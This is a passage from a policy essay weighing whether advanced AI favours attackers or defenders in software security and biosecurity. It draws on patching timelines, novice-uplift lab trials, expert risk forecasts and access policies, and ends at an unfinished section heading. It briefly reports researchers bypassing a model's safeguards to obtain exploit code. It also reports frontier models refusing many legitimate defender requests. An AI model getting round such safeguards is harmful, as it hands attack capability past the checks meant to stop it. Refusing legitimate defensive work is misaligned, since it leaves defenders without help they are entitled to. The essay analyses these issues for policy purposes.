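Anthropic thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage. It expects important code to become much more secure and hacking much less common, because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release a program. But it also says the interim period, in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, "presents new risks." Anthropic sells the models it is describing, so it has a commercial interest in this account, but its warning about the interim matches the data on its own dashboard.

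Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage so far because they can spend months of skilled work looking for a single flaw that defenders' automated tools have missed. If machines can find everything a skilled person can, finding flaws becomes easy for everybody, and attackers gain less from that long search. Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. It also hasn't seen the model find any flaw that the best human researchers couldn't have found. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

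This describes the top end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where defenders have searched so thoroughly that no flaws remain. But they can stay there only if they remove flaws at least as fast as new ones are added. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that new flaws might then appear as fast as anyone can find them.

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is more worried about what defenders can safely automate. In September he argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can." An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as stolen access that works, and automated tools learn well from such signals. A defender's software often gets no clear signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed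 intruder.

Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers, since a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. Chismon notes that a botched defense that takes the computers down can look as bad to a company's board as a successful attack. He therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

He suggests that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing reports of new threats, and judge riskier ones by how far their effects would spread, how serious and predictable those effects would be, how critical the system is, and whether someone could undo the action. But he thinks no one has yet worked out how to make autonomous defense safe enough to rely on, and he tells organizations to keep improving their security by traditional means in the meantime.

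Chismon's argument about signals applies better to running a network than to repairing a program. Mozilla's engineers have a fairly clear signal that a fix works, because a test that used to crash the browser stops crashing it. They can also try the fix on a copy of Firefox before anyone depends on it. A hospital can't easily test a change on a copy of its whole network, and it may not have a complete list of which machines rely on which. Balassone and colleagues' defenders had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Most of those that patched a flaw failed to keep everything running.

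So Anthropic and Chismon could both be right, about different parts of the sequence. AI may soon make it routine to release software with very few known flaws, while hospitals remain nervous about installing it. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, already lets some customers install AI-written patches before its own engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. A hospital that does this gets the fix sooner but has to do the testing itself.

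### Large companies and small hospitals

In a report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favor attackers or defenders, because both have many goals and ways to reach them. He writes that defenders could gain the advantage if AI can reliably do the jobs that now overwhelm security teams and if defenders keep up with new discoveries. Their advantage would come from controlling the systems that attackers have to get through, which lets them slow intruders down and put obstacles in their way.

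Mozilla met the second condition in April, when it fixed flaws nearly as fast as its tools found them. Murphy and Stone doubt that the firms they call trailing-edge will do the same. Only 19% of British businesses had given any staff cybersecurity training in the previous year, and trailing-edge firms tend to spend heavily on security only after a successful attack. This may have been sensible while skilled attackers were scarce. They were scarce partly because well-paid software jobs and the risk of prison kept many capable people out of crime.

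Suppose an attack on a small hospital costs $30,000 in skilled work and has a one-in-five chance of earning a $100,000 ransom. The attack would earn $20,000 on average, less than it costs, so a gang seeking profit would leave the hospital alone. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack becomes profitable even though the hospital's defenses haven't changed. These numbers are invented, but AISI's cost estimates for simulated attacks suggest that the work itself could become very cheap. This change matters less to a company like Google, because states with large budgets already attack it.

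Small hospitals get some protection from the large companies' work. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, the browser at the reception desk updates itself. Hackaday's October edition of *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 through October 2027, which should help organizations that haven't replaced it. But in November the network equipment maker SonicWall told customers with its older Gen 6 firewalls to replace them immediately, and a hospital can't do that without buying and setting up new hardware.

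Defenders can have very little time to act even when a fix exists. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH in November, and CISA gave US federal agencies three days to patch it. A hospital with a rule to patch within two weeks would be ahead of most British businesses, but it could still finish 11 days after that deadline.

### What this means for delay and speed

For Firefox, the net delay is probably close to zero. Mozilla shipped fixes for the first 271 flaws in the same month that Anthropic announced the model, and automatic updates install them for most users before attackers are likely to have a similar model.

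For a small hospital, the lag in fixing a flaw depends mainly on the slowest steps. Suppose finding a flaw in its scan-storage program takes one week, waiting for someone to check the report takes 12, writing the fix takes two, and installing it takes 13. The lag is then 28 weeks, so if the head start is 22 weeks, or about five months, the hospital has a net delay of six weeks.

A model that found flaws and wrote fixes instantly would still leave three weeks of that delay. A model that could also check reports instantly would remove it, since the 13 weeks of installation fit within the head start. But if the hospital takes a year to install anything, it will be exposed for at least 30 weeks, however good the model is.

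Nora therefore has a reasonable case for better models if they can take over the checking. Mozilla reports that better models improved its whole process because they were better at finding flaws, proving they were real and explaining them. Her case is weaker for models that are only better at finding flaws. By November, Anthropic's models had found over 30,000 candidate flaws that no outside firm had reviewed, and another 30,000 would not help a maintainer who can't get through the first batch.

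Felix's case depends on how much harm the slow organizations can do to everyone else. If half of all organizations have a net delay of six months and the other half have a net delay of two years, the earlier formula gives a best speed of about 1.4, which is much closer to Felix's choice than to Nora's. The formula gives the same speed for someone who thinks the two delays are equally likely. But it applies only where simultaneous failures make one another worse, which is more likely for hospitals than for unrelated businesses that each lose some customer records.

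Slowing frontier AI development would also help those hospitals only if someone used the extra time. Most of their delay comes from unread reports and uninstalled fixes, and people can reduce both at any speed of AI development. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Even if the fund pays for enough people to read the reports and write the fixes, hospitals would still need their own money and staff to install them.

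## Biology: how long protection takes to build

A hospital with a software flaw is usually waiting for someone to read a report or install an update. In an epidemic, it may have to wait for researchers to test a vaccine and for a manufacturer to build the factory that will produce it. AI could shorten some of these waits, but others depend on clinical trials, construction and legislation, so Nora's case is harder to make in biology than in software.

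### What each side has to do

Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs materials, enough laboratory skill, and knowledge of a suitable pathogen. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes technical barriers that currently make such attacks by lone individuals very unlikely. Future AI could lower these barriers by uncovering or spreading knowledge of dangerous pathogens, coaching people in laboratory work, or helping them plan.

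Defenders have to notice the outbreak, find a vaccine or drug, test it, get it past regulators, manufacture it and deliver it. Much of the knowledge they need is the same knowledge attackers need, as Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Even so, AI may help attackers more. The blogger oliviahelens, who works on biosecurity policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in recommendations she helped write there that a lack of information and practical know-how holds back attackers more than defenders, while a lack of physical things such as factories holds back defenders more. AI supplies information much more easily than factories. The earlier example of a ten-day attack and a hundred-day defense had the same pattern. But nobody has measured how large this difference is in biology, and attackers need equipment and materials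 too.

RAND (2026) suggests that cutting off access to materials and information may stop a lone individual. A well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers, so raising the cost of an attack and the chance of catching the attackers may be more realistic than blocking them.

### How long the defensive steps take

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the US or European regulatory process. He thinks this is partly because regulators assume most candidates don't work or aren't safe. AI might replace some of the slow experiments, for example by predicting whether a drug is toxic, choosing doses, or using existing data in place of some of the untreated patients in a trial. Trials can also be smaller when a drug works better.

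Amodei believes that approving treatments faster may help defend against biological attacks. But he warns that without reform, AI would overload regulators with new candidate treatments. So even on his optimistic account, better models won't get treatments to patients much sooner unless governments change the rules.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorized it that December. Nearly all of those eleven months went to testing, manufacturing and review, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days.

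This example makes human designers look faster than they usually are, because researchers had already studied related viruses for years. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of work. AI could save far more time on a pathogen like HIV, for which nobody knows what would work.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a pathogen, a plan the Longterm Wiki calls the "100 Days Mission". Vaccines usually take seven to eight years, and the COVID-19 vaccine took more than 300 days. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because emergency authorization requires less evidence than full approval. Once a vaccine was ready, factories would still have to produce enough doses for everyone.

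Work on protection also starts only when someone notices the disease. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, warns that public health systems often identify a threat after it has begun to spread.

Preventive measures can also be slow. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen customers and orders to keep dangerous sequences from people with no good reason to have them. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the White House issued a screening policy in November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in an executive order. The policy will not be in full force until October 2027, more than two years after that deadline.

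| Defensive step | How long it takes | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an outbreak | Often until after the disease has begun to spread | The analysis of samples, once someone has collected them |
| Designing a vaccine or drug | Days for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, but more than four decades so far for HIV | A great deal, especially for unfamiliar pathogens |
| Trials and approval | 7 to 8 years normally, or most of 11 months for COVID-19 | Some experiments, if regulators accept the substitutes |
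| Manufacture and delivery | Depends on which factories, stocks and staff are ready | Probably little |
| Introducing DNA screening | Over two years from the US deadline to full force | Very little, since most of the delay is political and administrative |

### Does AI give novices laboratory skill?

The slow steps matter less if AI doesn't help attackers much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week randomized trial in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks modeled on part of the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus. About half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The others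 had the internet but no language models.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance. People in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced people's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

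The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core tasks, because so few people finished them. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The participants had an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would first have to obtain. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

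Novices did much better with AI when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities. On a virology troubleshooting test described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%.

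One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. If so, better text from a chatbot might not help much. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on this barrier.

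The trial's records support a different explanation for at least some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzed one task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who got that far, the original analysis recorded 56 as having requested the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had received good advice and done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

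That is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, it shows that bad advice was a serious obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. So we can't infer from the trial how much a current model would help, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

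### What developers say about their own models

Developers have to decide how to release a model before such a trial could finish. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. That is a weaker finding than showing that the models did help. It is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, since a trial that would usually miss an effect as large as a doubling can't rule out meaningful help either.

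By 2026, developers were concerned about more than novices. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could substantially help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The distinction between known and novel weapons matters because defenders may already have tests, vaccines or drugs for a known pathogen.

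Hong and colleagues' trial included no experts, so it provides little evidence about the risk from well-resourced attackers. A trained biologist can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. The same model might therefore be more useful to an expert than to a novice, even though the expert has less to learn.

Outside experts disagree about how urgent the danger is. A Greek account of the *New York Times*'s September reporting, published on enikos.gr, quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, as saying chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk so far. He is more worried about models trained directly on genetic data. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told *The Irish Times* he was expecting biology's equivalent of Mythos.

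### How far safeguards might lower the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

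The experts then imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. Their median estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that frontier models stayed closed and had safeguards against users who try to get around their refusals, and that major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

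This is encouraging for Felix, who wants time to put such protections in place, but the protections would have to be much stronger than existing ones. The US policy covers only buyers with federal research money, so companies that serve private customers can still skip the checks. The Forecasting Research Institute's scenario also excludes open-weight frontier models, so the experts' 0.4% doesn't apply if leading developers keep publishing their models' parameters.

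If the experts' figures also held for later years, a two-year gap between AI gaining this ability in 2028 and safeguards arriving in 2030 would add about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic. If AI gained the ability in 2029 and governments kept to their schedule, the gap would add only 0.85 points. A slower pace helps here because legislators don't work faster when models improve. But if they responded to the slower pace by postponing the law until 2031, the gap would still be two years and the risk would be no lower.

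There is good reason to doubt the exact figures. The same experts thought the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, years earlier than most of them expected. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey by the institute in which another group's median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. Perhaps people give a test result less weight once it has happened than they expected to.

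The later group had expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. When they learned that only 5.2% had, their median forecast of an outbreak fell to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded in a later trial. They expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, but they made that forecast before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis.

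The forecasters also disagreed a great deal. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them gave a chance of 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. If two people's estimates of *k*, the danger from a given gap between attackers and defenders, differed by a factor of 200, the earlier formula implies that one would want to go about 14 times as fast as the other.

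### Protection that doesn't need advanced AI

Nora's argument requires protection that only better models can provide. Designing drugs and vaccines against unfamiliar pathogens may well be an example, and governments are paying for it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's aims include speeding up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and stopping AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

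Many other defenses need money more than better models. The recommendations that oliviahelens reproduces include larger stocks of respirators, factories kept ready to make vaccines, and large trials of ways to clean indoor air, such as ultraviolet light. These overlap with Buterin's proposals. The recommendations also include $80 million a year for an early-warning system to look for unfamiliar pathogens in samples from travelers, clinics and wastewater. AI could help analyze the samples, but the government could start collecting more of them with the tools it has.

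Such measures can buy time for a vaccine. Suppose health officials notice an outbreak after 100 infections, the total doubles every week, and a vaccine arrives 100 days later. About 2 million people will have caught the disease by then. If respirators and cleaner air slow the doubling to once every two weeks, the total will be about 14,000. Without them, the vaccine would have to arrive in 50 days to do as well. (These numbers are invented, and a vaccine doesn't reach everyone on the day it arrives.)

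Most of these defenses also work against any pathogen, so a city can buy respirators years before an attack. By contrast, developers usually can't make a vaccine against a new virus until someone has found the virus. Preparing the broader defenses is therefore a good use of any time gained from slower AI development.

Screening is partly an exception. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports a test suggesting that updated screening tools could catch most sequences disguised with current AI tools, but says nobody knows whether screening can keep up as those AI tools improve. Defenders may therefore need advanced AI to keep screening effective. Nora thus has a reason to want the people who maintain screening tools to have capable models, although their job would also be easier if attackers' design tools improved more slowly.

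A screening policy also needs money and wide coverage to work. Endy says it isn't clear whether the US standards agency will get the funds to do its part in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose work on open-weight models Nielsen cited, welcomes the policy but hopes companies will apply the checks to all their customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply.

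RAND also warns against relying on any single measure. It proposes nine, including safeguards on AI models, screening of materials, early warning and a rapid response to outbreaks. Some would take years to build and test, and several would be much less effective if the United States acted alone. RAND therefore argues against waiting until the danger is undeniable.

### Weeks of warning for software, years for biology

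Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that a few weeks may have been enough for some software makers, but that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure have long lead times. They think the United States won't be able to build resilience to biological weapons after it develops the models that make such weapons easier to create. They also think perfect resilience to pathogens would be nearly impossible, however early the work began.

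Limiting a model's release to selected defenders therefore achieves less in biology than in software. Mozilla could turn early access into a software update. A vaccine company with a similar three-month head start on a biology model might find a promising design, but it would still need a factory and volunteers for trials. A city government would get even less from early access, because a model can't stockpile respirators.

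Biological danger may also be harder to recognize. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (August 2026) that the danger is more likely to grow gradually than to appear when a model passes a clear line, because a biological attack still takes physical work. Officials could disagree for a long time about whether the danger had become serious.

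SecureBio wants governments to settle how they will judge this before they have to decide under pressure. It proposes requiring independent tests of any model the US government buys or uses, and giving some protection from lawsuits to developers that submit models and fix the problems found. It also wants standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models, and wants developers to withhold advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

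SecureBio makes some of these tests, so it has an interest in a larger market for testing. A reader of its post asked how anyone would show that a model with a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. This is a serious problem because the models in Hong and colleagues' trial did well on tests and still gave people bad advice. Standard tests would be more convincing if researchers regularly compared the scores with the results of new laboratory trials.

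Better tests would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer by giving governments a clearer warning, but they would help only if someone acted on it. If a stockpile takes three years to fill and the test gives one year's notice, a government that waits for the result before starting to fill it will be two years late.

### The cost of delay

Nora can reply that people need better biological defenses whether or not AI helps anyone make a weapon, because natural pandemics will keep happening. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, and advanced AI could halve the deaths. Each year without that AI would then lead to as many extra deaths, on average, as a 1% chance of such a pandemic. That 1% is slightly more than the 0.85 percentage points that missing safeguards added in the experts' forecast, and an epidemic in that forecast could be far smaller than COVID-19.

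The comparison depends heavily on her invented figures. If a human-caused epidemic killed ten times as many people as COVID-19, it would not be the smaller danger, even though it is less likely. AI might also prevent fewer than half the deaths if trials and factories remained the slowest steps, as they were in 2020. But she is right that a slowdown also harms people if it delays useful drugs, even if nobody can identify them.

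Slowing down new models also doesn't stop existing attackers. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, long before chatbots. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models that may have been aimed at weaponizing pathogens, and enikos.gr reports that requests about pathogens appear to have come from state laboratories. During a pause, a state with skilled biologists might make progress on weapons while companies waited for newer models that could help them design treatments.

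Felix could accept all this and still deny that frontier models in general need to advance faster. Some biological tools, such as AlphaFold, need far less computation than the largest models, so developers could perhaps improve drug design without speeding up everything else. The low computing requirement also makes such tools easier for attackers to obtain. Regulators could also prepare now for better evidence from AI, as Amodei suggests. This would make each new treatment available sooner at any pace of AI development.

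He and Nora could also agree on defenses that don't need advanced AI. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Science that screening is only one tool, and called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness against both natural and human-made pandemics. In the earlier model, defenses that halved the harm from natural outbreaks and from attacks would halve both *h* and *k*. Nora would still want to go four times as fast as Felix, but the total risk at either speed would fall by half.

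## Slowing some uses of AI while speeding others

Nora and Felix can agree to buy respirators and pay for hospital computer staff. It is less clear whether they could agree on an AI policy that slows what helps attackers and speeds up what helps defenders. Buterin's d/acc is one version of this approach, but it is mainly about which technologies to build. So far, governments and AI companies have focused more on deciding who gets a model, when they get it and what help comes with it.

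### Early access for defenders

A developer that gives selected defenders a model before anyone else lengthens their head start without slowing frontier development. This worked for Mozilla, which had the engineers to act on what Mythos Preview found, but most hospitals don't have the engineers to do the same.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares defenders' early access to AI with a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time but doesn't make or deliver a vaccine. China eliminated COVID-19 inside its borders for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few vulnerable old people took them. A wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon expect defenders to waste their head start in a similar way without triage, translation and distribution.

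Triage means choosing whom to help first. Governments could start with the security and cloud companies that serve the most customers, or with the services whose failure would do the most damage, such as water and power. Suppose there are 1,000 small hospitals and 20 engineers, each of whom needs a month to set up one hospital. In a five-month head start they reach 100. But if ten security companies look after 400 of the hospitals, and equipping each company takes one engineer three months, the same engineers can cover those 400 and still have time for 70 others. (The numbers are invented.)

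Translation means turning a model into a tool that a hospital can use without interrupting care. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital systems. One team is building simulations of whole hospitals so that people can test a fix before patients depend on it. To distribute such tools, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside organizations that couldn't set them up on their own.

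The figures on unpatched flaws support Ee and Kraprayoon's argument, since most of the delay comes after a model has found a flaw. But they admit that a hospital can't quickly develop the understanding its staff need to supervise a new tool. They also concede that early access delays useful products and makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about its model.

### Public money for defenses

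Public money can shorten the deployment lag at any speed of AI development. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It argues that these organizations often lack urgency and expertise as well as money, so a grant alone may not be enough. Some could get better protection by moving their data to a large cloud company, but their connection to it would remain a weak point.

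The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, takes some steps to speed up defense. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes, the steps where delays occur. But the order provides no new money. It asks officials to look for existing grants only for people developing AI that detects flaws, and detection is already the fastest step.

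### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

Vetted access lets a developer release a model widely while reserving its most dangerous skills for people it has checked. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI uses this label to mean that a suitably equipped Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them largely by itself. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release. Two days later, OpenAI announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026) and said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

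OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Organizations in its Daybreak program for defenders got the model first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version reviews code for security problems but won't write exploits. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that this group includes the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI plans to admit more defenders once it is confident that this would help defense and reduce the risks.

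Defenders therefore had a head start of only days with the ordinary model, but their head start with its ability to write exploits has no set end date.

Vetting also undoes some of the harm that restrictions do to defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Some of these refusals are unavoidable. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99% of attackers' requests and only 1% of everyone else's. It will still block about 1,000 honest requests for each malicious one. A company that knows who is asking can loosen the filter for the people it trusts.

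Developers can vet people for access to one AI capability at a time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When a Fable user asks about most topics in biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a plan to let a small number of researchers use Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still on. A vaccine designer doesn't need to break into networks, so keeping the hacking safeguards on hardly hinders defenders.

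Each AI company now writes its own rules for how its models can be used in biology. SecureBio wants a national standard, partly because some developers restrict whole categories of users while others publish their models openly. But a standard wouldn't catch a vetted scientist with bad intentions, and honest scientists would still have to wait for clinical trials.

### Delaying open-weight releases

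A developer can also wait before publishing a model's parameters. This lengthens defenders' head start, but usually by less than the wait. Suppose three companies will publish equally dangerous models five, seven and eleven months after frontier models gain some capability. If the first company waits an extra six months, attackers use the second company's model in month seven, and defenders gain only two months. If the second company also waits six months, defenders gain the full six.

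Any rule for when to publish an open-weight model has to assume that users will remove its safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the bar for approving one may therefore be prohibitively high. They want CAISI, the US government center that tests AI models, to develop suitable tests now, because otherwise frightened officials would probably ban open-weight models outright. A ban would hurt defenders who need to run a model on their own computers, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company.

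### Testing with the power to block release

Amodei proposes mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risk were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an airplane. To prevent political favoritism, the law would limit this power to those four risks. Amodei also proposes faster approval of drugs that AI helps design, so his plan could slow some uses of AI while speeding others.

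CSIS would also require tests, but wants them to take about 30 days, with a high bar for any longer delay. A month of testing gives defenders a longer head start only if they can use the model during that time. It would slow frontier development mainly by delaying income, since companies pay for new models partly with what they earn from earlier ones. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that any such system leaves a gap, because some of the most serious risks might come from models that companies use internally and never release.

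The small hospital example from the cybersecurity section makes the effects of these policies easier to compare. The hospital needed 28 weeks to get a flaw fixed and had a 22-week head start.

| Change | Deployment lag | Head start | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 weeks | 22 weeks | 6 weeks |
| The software's maker gets the model 10 weeks after other defenders | 38 weeks | 22 weeks | 16 weeks |
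| Defenders use the model during a test that delays release, and attackers' access, by 4 weeks | 28 weeks | 26 weeks | 2 weeks |
| One open-weight developer waits 8 weeks, but a rival publishes after 3 | 28 weeks | 25 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Public money cuts the wait for someone to check a report from 12 weeks to 4 | 20 weeks | 22 weeks | None |
| All AI developers go half as fast | 28 weeks | 44 weeks | None |

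Here, paying people to check reports helps the hospital as much as halving the speed of all AI development, without delaying any new model. But if the hospital took a year to install a fix instead of 13 weeks, it would be exposed for 37 weeks if the same money were spent on checking reports and 23 weeks under the general slowdown. Nora's preference for targeted measures is strongest where money can shorten the slow step.

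### How the US government handled Mythos

In June 2026 the US government tried both voluntary testing and a ban. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for testing powerful models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the administration had abruptly postponed a nearly identical version in late May. Under the signed order, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government and the developer would choose together. Under the White House text, nothing in this process authorizes mandatory licensing.

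On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders. On June 12 it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

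The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let a selected group of over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

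The ban shows that a government can cut off access to a closed model within hours, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. It doesn't show that cutting off access made anyone safer. If Anthropic is right about the other models, attackers lost little, while defenders using Mythos 5 lost their newest tool for two weeks. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it tested, so others could check at least part of its claim.

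The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such access, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. A company that had followed the voluntary process of June 2 could hardly have foreseen a licensing requirement ten days later, or known how to avoid one.

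Improvised bans can also discourage people from reporting danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a developer who finds alarming biological capabilities in a new model may now hesitate to tell the government, which would give defenders less warning. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards might also hesitate if reporting it could shut down a product that millions of people use.

Anthropic itself had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. After the ban, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would rate a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. If a common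 scale had existed, officials could at least have checked the technique against it before they acted.

### Separating useful skills from dangerous ones

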